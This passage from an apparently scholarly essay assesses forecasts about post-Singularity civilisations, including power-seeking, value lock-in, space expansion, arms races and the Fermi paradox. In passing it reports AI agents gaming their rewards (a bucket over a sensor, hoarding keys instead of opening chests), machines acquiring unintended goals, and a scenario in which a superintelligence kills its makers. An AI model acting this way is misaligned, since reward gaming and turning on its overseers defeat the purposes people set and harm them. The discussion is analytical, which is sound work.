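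These criticisms weaken predictions of catastrophe more than they weaken forecasting in general. A forecaster can predict that a civilisation will gather more energy without showing that it would do so regardless of the consequences. Gallow's assumption that desires are random is also one he grants Bostrom for the sake of argument. Real machines get their goals from training and design, and many of the goals people might choose, such as curing diseases or supporting as many happy lives as possible, have no natural stopping point. More resources would nearly always help with these goals, but would add little to a goal that an agent can fully achieve with what it already has.

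Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis that power is useful for a wide range of goals. He doubts that the thesis alone is much use for predicting what agents will do, because people often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He thinks it is more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. A superintelligence that already sets a civilisation's course might well be such an agent.

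### Competition and what spreads

Selection might allow a forecast even if superintelligences want quite different things. When many of them compete, copy themselves and pass on their traits, the ones that spread fastest will eventually make up most of the population, whatever the rest prefer. Hanson reasoned about posthumans this way. Finney, who had argued that a butterfly can predict people without understanding them, thought this might be an example of a simple conclusion that people could reach about minds they could not understand.

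A small advantage in growth rate is enough for one group to dominate a population if the advantage lasts. Suppose 1 per cent of a population doubles every 100 years while the rest doubles every 110 years. After about 14,600 years, the faster group will make up 99 per cent of the population. That is a long time in human history but very short compared with the life of a galaxy.

The argument depends on having many competitors. One superintelligence in firm control could forbid copying, or make only copies that behave exactly as it does, and selection could not operate. Bostrom calls a civilisation a *singleton* if it has a single highest authority that can settle its internal conflicts. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković consider singletons plausible because such an authority could stop a faction from destroying everyone. In 1998 Bostrom thought that economic reasoning would predict some of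 the behaviour of independent competing superintelligences, but he suspected that such competitors might not exist. A few equally matched superintelligences might also agree to stop competing, and enforce the agreement better than people could.

Selection could still act between civilisations when each is a singleton. Sandberg and colleagues note that impatient civilisations may never begin projects that take millions of years, so only patient ones would act on the largest scales. This predicts which civilisations will occupy the most space, but a particular civilisation may do something else. Suppose 99 civilisations stay at their home stars and one spreads to a million stars. Someone who guesses that a randomly chosen civilisation has expanded will be wrong 99 times in 100, even though that one civilisation holds 99.99 per cent of the occupied stars.

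### Goals inherited from the founders

In 1998 Bostrom proposed a way to predict much more. He argued that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so should be able to influence what they value. Only a fairly small number of values are likely to appeal to the most influential people of the time. A superintelligence could in principle want only to maximise the number of park benches, he wrote, but it is hard to imagine why anybody would build one that did. With advanced technology, a superintelligence would gradually rearrange matter towards an end state in which the world contains as much as possible of whatever it values. Bostrom called this the *track hypothesis*, because history would follow one of a few tracks, each leading to a different end state.

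If the hypothesis is true, forecasters who know the founders can narrow the future to a short list of possibilities. Bostrom admitted that these forecasters might still know little about each possibility, since it could be very hard to work out, for example, which arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure.

The founders may also have no goal that can be maximised. For example, they might ask their machines to keep the peace and let each generation decide how to live, which sets no end state. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that even a civilisation with firm values might doubt them and hedge by leaving room for others.

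A more serious objection is that machines may acquire goals that nobody intended. Bostrom said this would take a serious mistake, but researchers have since found that smaller versions of the mistake are easy to make. Thorstad describes an agent that put a bucket over its head because its designers had rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to value the keys and kept collecting them while ignoring the chests.

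Thorstad thinks that such errors will become rarer and less extreme as systems learn from broader experience. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer rejected the plan on moral grounds. This shows that the model could identify a bad plan, but it is only weak evidence of how a much more capable system would act when it was not being questioned.

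Even goals that start out as intended may change later. Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would not alter its most fundamental values, and the bias towards keeping one's desires that Gallow describes gives this some support. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. This argument seems weaker when the agent is designing a successor, since the agent still has the goal and so has a reason to pass it on.

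Founders could also try to use engineering to lock in their values. Sandberg and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes can protect stored information with any desired accuracy. Suppose a civilisation keeps 11 copies of its founding goals, each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage every century, and at the end of each century the majority version replaces the others. The chance of losing the original text over 100 million years is less than 1 in 2,000.

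Protecting a civilisation's values from accidental damage is easier than keeping their interpretation stable. Even a perfectly preserved instruction to promote human welfare would need interpreting once humans had changed beyond recognition, and interpreters could come to read the same text differently. Locked-in values would make the future easier to predict but not necessarily better, because they would also preserve any mistakes the founders had made.

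### Will such a civilisation expand into space?

In 1998, Bostrom forecast that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that spreads outwards as a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

Physics limits how fast such a wave can grow. If it moves at a constant speed, the volume inside it increases with the cube of time, so $t$ years after the start that volume grows by a fraction $3/t$ a year. That is 0.3 per cent a year after 1,000 years and 0.0003 per cent after a million. No civilisation could keep doubling its supply of matter every century for long. But physics does not seem to rule out the expansion itself. Sandberg and Armstrong had earlier calculated that the resources of one solar system would be enough to send self-copying machines to almost every other system in a large part of the visible universe.

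Civilisations with different goals may share a motive to expand, because more matter is useful for many goals. This is an example of instrumental convergence. A civilisation that values happiness could use the matter to create more happy minds, and one that values knowledge could use it to store and process more information. The motive is weaker for goals that depend on staying in touch, because the expansion of the universe will eventually cut distant regions off from one another. A cautious superintelligence might also worry that its colonies would change their goals and return as rivals.

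Selection matters if several groups are free to leave, because any one of them can start expanding. If a civilisation contains ten independent groups, each with a 20 per cent chance of wanting to expand, the chance that at least one does is 89 per cent. Under a singleton with the same inclinations, the chance is 20 per cent. It would also be close to 20 per cent if the ten groups had all inherited the same values.

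The founders' goals could determine whether a civilisation expands. One built to create as much pleasure as possible would almost certainly expand, while one built to protect a particular planet might send out a few defences and expand no further.

These considerations overlap, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. Still, expansion looks more likely than not when several groups can act independently, or when a singleton has an open-ended goal. The forecast also doesn't depend much on disputed details. Sandberg and colleagues expect a civilisation to gather matter and then sleep, while Bennett and colleagues see no reason for it to sleep, but on either view it has reason to take control of the matter first. Bostrom's claim about the speed of expansion is less secure, since it also depends on how much of a hurry the civilisation is in. The absence of visible expansion by other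 civilisations is a reason to be cautious about the whole forecast.

### Whether people can steer

Bostrom's practical objection to total unpredictability was that it would leave people with no reason to try to make the Singularity go well. That consequence is unwelcome, but it is not evidence that total unpredictability is false. The objection would refute the claim only if people already knew that they could influence the outcome. To know that, they would need evidence that some present action, such as giving a machine a particular goal, makes some later result more likely. Such evidence would count against total unpredictability directly, without any need for the practical objection.

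Even if people could foresee nothing beyond the Singularity, they could still care about when it happens, because they can predict something about the years before it. And if they can foresee even a little of what follows the Singularity, trying to steer the outcome may be well worth the effort. In a population of eight billion, an action that raised the chance of human survival by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average.

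People who are unsure whether the claim is true have a reason to act as if it were false. If it is true, they will have wasted some effort, but if it is false, their effort could matter enormously.

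## Whether technological civilisations tend to reach a Singularity

Forecasts about life after a Singularity apply to other civilisations only if some of them reach one. Writers on extraterrestrial life often take this for granted. For example, *Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025), a study of how long civilisations stay detectable, calls it "reasonable to assume" that any others that exist now went through such a transition long ago.

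The *convergence claim* is that technological civilisations tend to create minds more capable than their own, however much their biology and history differ. A technological civilisation here is a society, human or not, that can build machines and that others could in principle detect across interstellar distances. "Tend to" can mean many things, but a natural minimum is that more than half of these civilisations create such minds.

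### Four conditions

A civilisation reaches its Singularity only if four conditions hold:

1. Minds more capable than its own are possible, and its engineers or biologists could make them.
2. The civilisation survives long enough to do so.
3. Somebody in it has a reason to make them.
4. Nothing stops the work for good.

The chance of a Singularity is the product of the four probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. If each is 80 per cent, the product is 41 per cent, so a Singularity can be unlikely even when each condition is likely. The table uses invented figures to show how much the result depends on each condition.

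| Condition | Favourable case | Most civilisations die young | Most hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Survives long enough | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Has a reason | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Nothing stops it | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Reaches a Singularity | 62% | 8% | 14% |

Unlike the other rows, the first concerns a fact that is probably the same for every civilisation, because the laws of physics are the same everywhere: whether anyone can make better minds than evolution did. The 95 per cent is the confidence that someone can. In the favourable case, the true share of civilisations that reach a Singularity is therefore either about 65 per cent or close to zero, and 62 per cent is the weighted average of the two.

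That confidence seems justified. Chalmers argues that evolution is unlikely to have come close to the limits of intelligence, and his point is stronger because evolution worked without foresight and under tight constraints on energy and the size of a baby's head. Most of the disagreement concerns the other three conditions.

Survival and obstruction are partly a matter of timing. Suppose that in each century a civilisation has a chance $a$ of reaching its Singularity and a chance $b$ of meeting something that rules one out for ever. If both chances stay constant, the probability that it gets there eventually is

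$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

The result is two thirds when $a$ is 10 per cent and $b$ is 5 per cent, and also when they are 1 per cent and half a per cent. A slow civilisation is therefore as likely to reach a Singularity as a fast one if it is safer in the same proportion.

### The case for convergence

The most general argument, which does not mention minds, is the *Technological Completion Conjecture* that Bostrom (2009) proposes in *The Future of Humanity*. It states that as long as research does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where one pours decides which piles grow first, but anyone who keeps pouring will fill the whole box.

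Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though other research continues. He also points out that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. A civilisation could learn how to build a superhuman mind and choose not to, so the conjecture does not establish that anybody would want to build one.

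Vinge argued in 1993 that if the technological Singularity "can happen, it will", because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, since banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought a machine with rules strict enough to restrain it would be clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

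Vinge was more guarded in 1998, when Yudkowsky argued that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge found this attractive, but noticed that many successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not the claims were true.

The historian of science Steven Dick (2003) extends the argument to the whole universe in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*. His *Intelligence Principle* holds that cultures evolve mainly through the drive to preserve and increase their knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". A society with the opportunity would take it, or "fail to do so at its own peril". Much of this repeats Vinge's competition argument, but Dick also considers how long civilisations may have had to develop. The oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence takes five billion years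 to evolve, as it roughly did on Earth, the first civilisations could be 7.5 billion years old, and the first in our galaxy four or five billion.

Dick concludes that we probably live in a *postbiological* universe, in which most intelligence is artificial. He expects a civilisation to stay biological for about its first century of electronic technology, to mix people with machines for up to a thousand years, and to be postbiological after that. If the biological period lasts a thousand years and the postbiological period lasts a billion, only one civilisation in a million would be biological at any given time.

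That ratio measures how long each stage lasts, and is very weak evidence of how many civilisations make the transition. Suppose only one in a thousand does, and the rest die out after their first thousand years. The few that succeed would last a million times longer than those that fail, so about 99.9 per cent of the civilisations in existence at any moment would be postbiological. Most existing civilisations could therefore be postbiological even if the convergence claim is false.

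Dick acknowledges that little supports the principle. There is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution on Earth, let alone elsewhere, and he writes that this leaves only extrapolating current trends and applying some very general evolutionary concepts.

Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019) also rely mostly on extrapolation in *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology*. They define the Singularity as the point at which computers overtake the human brain, call its arrival on Earth seemingly "inevitable", and add that older civilisations may have passed theirs long ago. Their evidence is that Moore's law had held for half a century, that the program AlphaZero had taught itself chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, and that quantum computers might take over when transistors can't shrink any further.

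Some of their own figures weaken the case for relying on hardware. They note that elephants have more than twice as many neurons as people, while bees navigate, communicate and organise a society with about a million. They infer that programming matters at least as much as capacity. If so, growth in transistor counts cannot show that the Singularity must come. Later AI systems provide much better evidence than AlphaZero did, but only about one planet. Older civilisations have had more time to destroy themselves as well as to build superhuman minds.

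### De Visscher's simulated galaxies

A simulation by the engineer Alex De Visscher looks like independent support. It uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number $N$ of detectable civilisations in the galaxy:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

Here $R_*$ is the number of stars that form each year, $f_p$ is the fraction of them with planets, and $n_e$ is the average number of potentially habitable planets per star. The next three factors are the fraction of those planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of planets with intelligent life that develop detectable technology. The last factor, $L$, is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

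Nobody knows most of these values, so De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, drew each at random from a wide range and ran the calculation 100,000 times for both biological civilisations and artificial intelligences. The two versions differ in only two inputs. First, producing an AI requires an extra step, which he assumes is as hard as developing interstellar communication. Second, although lifetimes range from 100 years to ten billion for both kinds, the median in the base case is 1,000 years for biological civilisations and a million for AIs.

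| Median lifetimes (biological / AI) | AI present | Biological only | Neither | AI share of inhabited galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 1 million years | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% | 75% |
| 1 million / 1 million years | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% | 62% |
| 1,000 / 100 million years | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% | 96% |

De Visscher says that AI dominates any simulated galaxy with more than one AI, however many biological civilisations it also contains. In two of his three scenarios, this happens in slightly under half of all simulated galaxies but in a clear majority of the inhabited ones.

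The results depend heavily on the counting rule. In the second scenario neither kind outlives the other, and the median number of biological civilisations is about a hundred times the median number of AIs, yet AI still "dominates" 48 per cent of galaxies. De Visscher defends the rule by predicting that AIs would jump quickly across thousands of light years and then fill in the gaps, so they would soon be everywhere. He may be right, but he is forecasting what AIs would do after a Singularity, and he writes in the same passage that nobody can predict what technology will look like by then.

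The simulation takes the answer to the convergence question as an input. De Visscher's stated range implies that, in a typical draw, one communicating species in ten builds an AI. The medians he reports for the second scenario suggest a figure closer to one in a hundred. On either figure, most of his simulated civilisations never reach the point that they would tend to reach if the convergence claim were true. AI comes out ahead because a galaxy needs only a few successes to count. If a galaxy has produced 1,000 civilisations and each had a 1 per cent chance of building an AI, the chance that at least one did is 99.996 per cent.

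The result does hold up well if life is rare. De Visscher reran the model with life so rare that about 95 per cent of galaxies were empty, and AI was still more than twice as common as biology in the rest. This is unsurprising, since the rarity of life affects both equally.

### Self-destruction

A civilisation that can build superhuman minds can probably also build very dangerous weapons. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) gives a simple model of the danger. If a million people could each end civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year, the yearly risk would be one in a thousand, and half of such civilisations would be gone after about 700 years. At that rate, 90 per cent of civilisations that needed another century to reach a Singularity would survive that long, but fewer than 1 per cent of those that needed 5,000 years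 would. A danger of this size would therefore stop most civilisations from reaching a Singularity only if superhuman minds took a long time to build.

Garrett (2024), a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, suggests in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI is a *Great Filter*, a barrier that stops nearly every civilisation. Rival groups would turn AI into weapons even before it became superintelligent, and its speed could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. A superintelligence might later see its makers as a nuisance and kill them, perhaps with an engineered virus. Settling other planets would reduce the risk of one disaster destroying a whole civilisation, but Garrett expects AI to advance much faster than space travel, because rockets face energy and material limits that software largely avoids.

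From this Garrett infers that civilisations remain detectable for only 100 to 200 years. Using optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, he gets $N \approx 0.01L$, which for these lifetimes means one or two civilisations in the galaxy at a time. The short lifetime depends on his assumption that the catastrophe arrives before a civilisation has settled other planets, and he has no case of such a catastrophe to measure.

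In one of the two scenarios in Garrett's proposal, nuclear war destroys the civilisation before its Singularity, which counts against convergence. In the other, superintelligence kills its makers, so the civilisation has already had its Singularity and the convergence claim holds for it. This second scenario also leaves a superintelligence behind. Garrett writes that postbiological civilisations would be especially well adapted to exploring space, and he gives much less reason to expect that they die as well.

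Competition can also keep civilisations from reaching a Singularity. In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined two countries that both believe the first to build a superhuman mind will win outright. Each spies on the other with better and better tools, the race comes down to its final hours, and both take enormous risks. He thought that this "might be a real extinction event". Rivalry gives a civilisation its strongest reason to build such minds, but it also lowers the civilisation's chance of surviving the attempt.

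### Stalls and limits

A civilisation might also survive but stall before reaching a Singularity. This would happen under Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which each doubling of hardware power brings the same fixed improvement in software. Ten such improvements would require a thousandfold increase in hardware power, and a hundred would require an increase by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Further improvement would always be possible in principle, but the civilisation would soon lack the resources for it.

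Hardware might also have much further to go than most people thought. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which one minority put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case computers could be short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing the first gap takes 20 years and the second 66. Provided hardware keeps improving for that long, the delay matters to a forecaster but is trivial for a civilisation.

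Bostrom generalises this reply. If a goal is hard only because it requires many steps, each of them feasible, a civilisation that keeps going will reach it. Progress would stall permanently only if the difficulty were of a different kind, such as a need for systems so complex and intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. The barrier would also have to block every route to the goal. Murphy's Counterpoint concerns software, so it would not stop a civilisation from breeding or engineering more intelligent children.

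Vinge treated Stent's end of progress as the likely result of a technical stall, but Stent's own book, *The Coming of the Golden Age*, gave a different cause. According to the Kirkus review, Stent connected the belief in progress with a will to power, which Western societies passed on through the work ethic and satisfied by conquering a "hostile" nature. He thought progress was succeeding so fast that it would bring about its own end. Dickerson's review for Caltech describes the first half of the book, titled "The Rise and Fall of Molecular Genetics", as Stent's personal history of his field. A field can run out of exciting questions, but its best people can then move to another, so a whole civilisation would stop progressing only if every field ran out or nearly everyone lost the drive to continue.

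Another group of writers expects growth to stop for lack of resources. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any civilisation. Earth has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate, so a society whose consumption keeps doubling must eventually slow down or collapse. People now use about 20 trillion watts. If that grew by 2 per cent a year, then in about 460 years they would be using as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

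This is a strong argument against endless growth, but a Singularity needs only enough computing power and skill at one time. Haqq-Misra and Baum stress that slow-growing human societies are as intelligent as any others, and that a slow-growing humanity could still settle space. Presumably it could also build better minds. Collapse is the greater threat to convergence, though it may only postpone a Singularity. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but never recover from. If each cycle of collapse and recovery brought a 5 per cent chance of a Singularity and a 1 per cent chance of extinction, five civilisations in six would eventually reach a Singularity.

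*A Less Terrifying Universe* (Corbet, 2025) proposes a limit on technology as well as on energy. Corbet, an astrophysicist, starts from a principle of "radical mundanity", under which we should prefer the least extreme explanation that physics allows. On this view, the galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations, perhaps 100,000, and the technology of nearly all of them has levelled off somewhat above ours. They have built no vast structures around their stars and made no further inventions as momentous as the harnessing of electricity. Corbet cites three signs that progress is already slowing: a study's finding that papers and patents are becoming less disruptive, the faltering of Moore's law, and the fall in American energy use per head since 1979.

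An advantage of this argument is that it could apply to every civilisation, since a limit on what science can do with matter would bind them all, however different their bodies and politics. But Corbet's best evidence concerns energy and engineering, and a superhuman mind might not need much of either, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. On AI, Corbet says only that present systems appear far from general intelligence, which was a safer judgement in 2025 than it is now, and that a Singularity may not occur or would affect the virtual world much more than the physical one. A Singularity that mainly affected the virtual world would still have occurred, so every civilisation in a galaxy could have passed its Singularity even if the galaxy were as mundane as Corbet describes, with no great engineering works anywhere.

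### Losing interest

A civilisation might be able to build superhuman minds but choose not to. Corbet suggests that civilisations stop exploring the galaxy when boredom and fear outweigh curiosity, as each new world teaches them less and they worry that their intelligent probes might turn on them. Fear is a better reason than boredom to expect a civilisation to stop short of a Singularity, since a society too frightened to release intelligent probes might well refuse to build intelligent machines at home. Boredom is a poor reason because the first superhuman mind would be unlike anything the civilisation had met before.

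Most recent writing on lost interest concerns what happens after a Singularity. In 2026 Popov suggested that AI would act as a "rationality filter", because a rational machine would not share the desire for prestige that draws people into space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) replies that what is rational depends on one's goals, and that preserving life or knowledge could be a good reason to expand. The same argument applies before a Singularity. A contented society has no use for a cleverer mind as a status symbol, but it may still want one to cure diseases or deflect an asteroid.

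A loss of interest only has to affect about half of all civilisations to defeat the convergence claim, but it has to affect almost everyone within each of those. If a million people could build such a mind and 99.99 per cent of them had no wish to, a hundred would still want to try.

### Competition against restraint

A civilisation whose members want superhuman minds might still adopt a policy of never making them. Vinge replies that rivals would break any such agreement. His argument is strong when the first rival to make such minds can expect to benefit, but weaker when that rival may be among the victims.

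Suppose two states each value the present situation at 100. If one builds a superhuman mind while the other holds back, the builder gets 120 and the other gets 50. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 85 on average. Whoever builds the mind, there is a probability $d$ that it kills everyone, an outcome both states value at zero.

If the rival holds back, building is worth $120(1-d)$, which is better than the 100 from holding back only when $d$ is below one sixth, or about 17 per cent. If the rival is racing, joining in is worth $85(1-d)$ and holding back only $50(1-d)$, so joining is always better. When both sides believe the danger is below 17 per cent, each will race whatever the other does, as Vinge expected. When they believe it is higher, each would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too. Governments in deadly fear would then keep building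 only if they could not trust or check on one another.

Checking gets harder as the number of competitors grows. If 20 groups could build such a mind and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is only 36 per cent. The competition argument does not apply to a civilisation that is already a singleton, because with no competitors it can forbid the work without worrying that somebody else will build one first.

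Bostrom lists four difficulties in making restraint last. Enough people have to become unwilling to continue, the ban has to reach every country and underground movement, and it has to hold for tens of thousands of years or more. Fourth, the methods used to achieve this, such as mind control or worldwide surveillance, might transform human life so deeply that the result would count as posthuman. This last difficulty matters less here, because Bostrom's "posthuman" covers many kinds of radical change. A state that watched everyone with cameras and simple software could be horrifying without containing any mind more capable than a person's.

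Dick expects moral objections to fade in the long term. He grants that AI enthusiasts may underestimate them, and says the American controversy over abortion "pales in significance" beside the replacement of the species. He also quotes a 1966 book by MacGowan and Ordway, who thought a society could avoid domination by its machines only by keeping them distinctly less intelligent than itself and regularly destroying them or wiping their memories.

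The arithmetic supports Dick if the yearly risk of failure stays constant. A ban with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year lasts 1,000 years on average, and its chance of lasting 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000. But a regime might become more secure with age. If the yearly risk began at 0.1 per cent and halved every century, the ban would have about an 82 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Bostrom similarly writes that a very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance could preserve its status quo.

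A ban also need not last for ever to prevent a Singularity, as long as it lasts until the civilisation dies out. If the yearly chance that the ban fails and the yearly chance of extinction from some other cause are both 0.1 per cent, half of the civilisations that adopt a ban will die out before it fails. Few people who favour restraint would call that a success, but it still counts against the claim that civilisations tend to reach a Singularity.

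Competition therefore gives good support to the narrower claim that a civilisation will probably build superhuman minds, if it survives, when it has many rival groups with moderate fears and poor means of checking on one another. How many civilisations fit that description depends on alien politics. Corbet mentions species whose intelligence might belong to the group instead of the individual, as an ant colony's does. Such a species might have far fewer internal rivals than we have.

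### One unfinished case

Ours is the only technological civilisation anyone has observed, and it has not yet reached a Singularity. Dick notes that our history shows only that such a civilisation can last about a century, counting from the first radio transmissions. He cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that ours has a 70 per cent chance of lasting another five centuries, but that is a judgement about one civilisation, not a survival rate measured across many.

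Human history contains some smaller tests of whether societies tend to make the same advances. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, which suggests that societies like ours tend to discover it. The Industrial Revolution began only once, and then spread too quickly for anyone to learn whether another society would have had its own. Bostrom allows that a rerun of human history might have had no such revolution, only a slow, steady trickle of inventions. Today's rival AI laboratories are not independent tests either, because they share the same science, the same chips and many of the same people.

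If Earth reaches a Singularity, there will be one completed case. Suppose a forecaster starts by treating every possible share of technological civilisations that reach a Singularity, from none to all, as equally likely. That one case would raise the average estimate from 50 to 67 per cent, but the forecaster could still say with 90 per cent confidence only that the share lies between 22 and 97 per cent.

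Earth is a biased sample, because people ask whether civilisations tend to reach a Singularity when their own seems to be getting close to one. A civilisation that destroyed itself early has nobody left to ask, and one that never developed computers may not have thought of the question. Those who ask will therefore usually live in civilisations that have already come most of the way to a Singularity, and their own history will make that progress look more typical than it is.

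## The silent sky as evidence

If technological civilisations tend to reach a Singularity, some should have reached one long ago, yet nobody has found a trace of any other civilisation. The *Fermi paradox* is the tension between arguments that other civilisations should be common and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was.

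In *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković (2009) gives estimates of one million to 100 million years for a civilisation to settle the whole galaxy. About half of the Milky Way's Earth-like planets are at least 1.9 billion years older than Earth. Even at the slowest of these rates, a civilisation that developed on one of those planets at our pace would have had time to settle the galaxy 19 times. The lack of any sign of aliens would be puzzling even if they didn't want to talk, because settlers, probes and large engineering works can be visible without any message.

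A Singularity seems to make the paradox worse, since superintelligences should be better at crossing space than their makers. Several writers have nevertheless used it to resolve the paradox, proposing that post-Singularity civilisations exist, perhaps in great numbers, but that people cannot recognise them.

### Too strange to recognise

In the mid-1990s, *Wired* published *Singular Visionary*, Kelly's interview with Vinge. Kelly asked whether Vinge saw any evidence that we were heading towards a singularity, and Vinge answered that a singularity might explain the Fermi paradox. He knew of two older explanations, that civilisations exterminate themselves or that they become so weird that no one can interact with them. He had come to take the second more seriously because he could "see us becoming weird".

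If civilisations become too strange for us to understand after a Singularity, that would explain why none of them talk to us. It would not explain why we have found no alien machines in the solar system, or why other galaxies look natural, because a civilisation can be very strange and still be easy to see.

By 1998 Vinge favoured a different explanation, writing in his reply to the scientist and novelist David Brin that intelligence as a "self-lethal adaptation" would explain the paradox better than the Singularity. He gave no reason, but a possible one is that a civilisation that dies early stops building things, while one that passes its Singularity gains the power to build far more. In 2003 he told Blaschke that the Singularity and the paradox were almost "the dual of each other", the first lying ahead of us in time and the second around us in space. He expected aliens to be significantly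 less intelligible after their Singularity than before it. He also found it hard to imagine a plausible interstellar civilisation that had not yet had one, which would mean that the civilisations easiest to notice are also the hardest to understand.

The astronomer Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, suggests that people might be like primates in Africa with a passenger jet flying overhead. The primates cannot understand the jet, but they can hear it. Astronomers, too, can notice that something is odd without knowing what it is, and they have done so many times with objects that turned out to be natural. Djorgovski recommends looking for waste heat. A preprint, *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026), likewise treats the paradox as a question about how good we are at detection, which depends on the kind of trace.

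### A window that closes

The astronomer Carl Sagan quantified the idea in *On the Detectivity of Advanced Galactic Civilizations* (1973). Sagan argued that civilisations far enough ahead of us will use technologies and laws of nature that we do not know, and will probably have little interest in talking to us. He called the point where this happens the *communication horizon*. Using earlier rough estimates, he calculated that if the horizon lies about 1,000 years in our future, only about one technical civilisation in 10,000 is accessible to us. The same fraction results if civilisations last ten million years on average and we find them at random ages, since 1,000 years is a ten-thousandth of ten million.

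The nearest accessible society would then be about 10,000 light years away. Its signals would take 10,000 years to reach us, ten times as long as it spends inside the horizon, so it would have left the accessible stage long before we heard them. Sagan thought a very small fraction of advanced societies might keep using "antique communication modes" for the benefit of newcomers. He suggested looking for these societies in nearby galaxies, where one telescope can cover billions of stars at once.

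Sagan's 1,000 years was an assumption. Garrett's *Blink and you'll miss it* replaces it with a calculation. A civilisation's technological level, $K$, grows exponentially at a rate $\alpha$. Below a level $K_{\min}$ its technology is too weak for us to detect, and above $K_{\max}$ it may depend on physics we do not know. The time it takes to climb from one level to the other is the detection window:

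$$\tau = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln 2}{\text{doubling time}}$$

Garrett considers it reasonable to assume that a technology improves a millionfold before it becomes obsolete. That is about 20 doublings, so the window lasts about 20 doubling times. The last column of the table uses his optimistic estimate of one detectable civilisation in the galaxy for every 100 years of the window.

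| Doubling time | Garrett's example | Detection window | Detectable at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | Pre-industrial growth | 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | Mid-to-late twentieth century | 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | Rapid growth | 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year | Self-improving superintelligence | 20 years | 0.2 |

The millionfold figure is a guess, but the length of the window is not very sensitive to it. With a range of $10^{15}$, the window would last 50 doubling times, only two and a half times as long.

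The result depends much more heavily on the assumption that technology past $K_{\max}$ is invisible. The equation gives only the time a civilisation takes to reach that level, so it leaves out any later period of visibility. If one fast-growing civilisation in a hundred leaves behind something that stays visible for a million years, the average civilisation is visible for about 10,000 years instead of 20, and the galaxy should contain about 100 detectable civilisations instead of 0.2.

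Garrett grants that civilisations might leave long-lived automatic beacons, although he thinks we would perhaps have seen them by now. He also grants that an advanced AI might build better radio beacons than its makers did instead of giving radio up. He expects very large structures around stars to last for millions of years and wants astronomers to look for them. His model therefore works best as an explanation of why radio searches fail.

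Even for radio, the evidence from Earth, the only known case, is ambiguous. In less than 50 years, Earth went from a few powerful broadcasting aerials to billions of weak mobile devices, and Garrett cites this change in support of the model. But he also reports simulations in which the combined leakage from our mobile networks and radar would still be detectable to an advanced civilisation.

If growth rates vary in this model, the slowest-growing civilisations stay detectable longest and are the easiest to find. Suppose nine civilisations in ten double their technology every year and the tenth doubles its technology every century. The slow ones would make up 92 per cent of those detectable at any time, so astronomers who found a few civilisations might wrongly conclude that superintelligence was rare.

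The upper level also depends on the observer as much as on the civilisation, and it rises as our physics and instruments improve. In this respect it resembles a prediction horizon.

### Withdrawal into inner space

In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart offers a reason why advanced civilisations should all disappear. He compares the universe to a living thing. Much of biology is unpredictable, but development follows the same course every time, as when identical twins grow up alike. Smart proposes that a similar process guides all sufficiently advanced civilisations into "inner space". They would move to ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing, and end in something like a black hole.

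Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020) quotes a passage in which Smart treats civilisations that stay in ordinary space as developmental failures that should be very rare. He expects to see at most brief broadcasts or subtle engineering by young civilisations, in small parts of a few galaxies.

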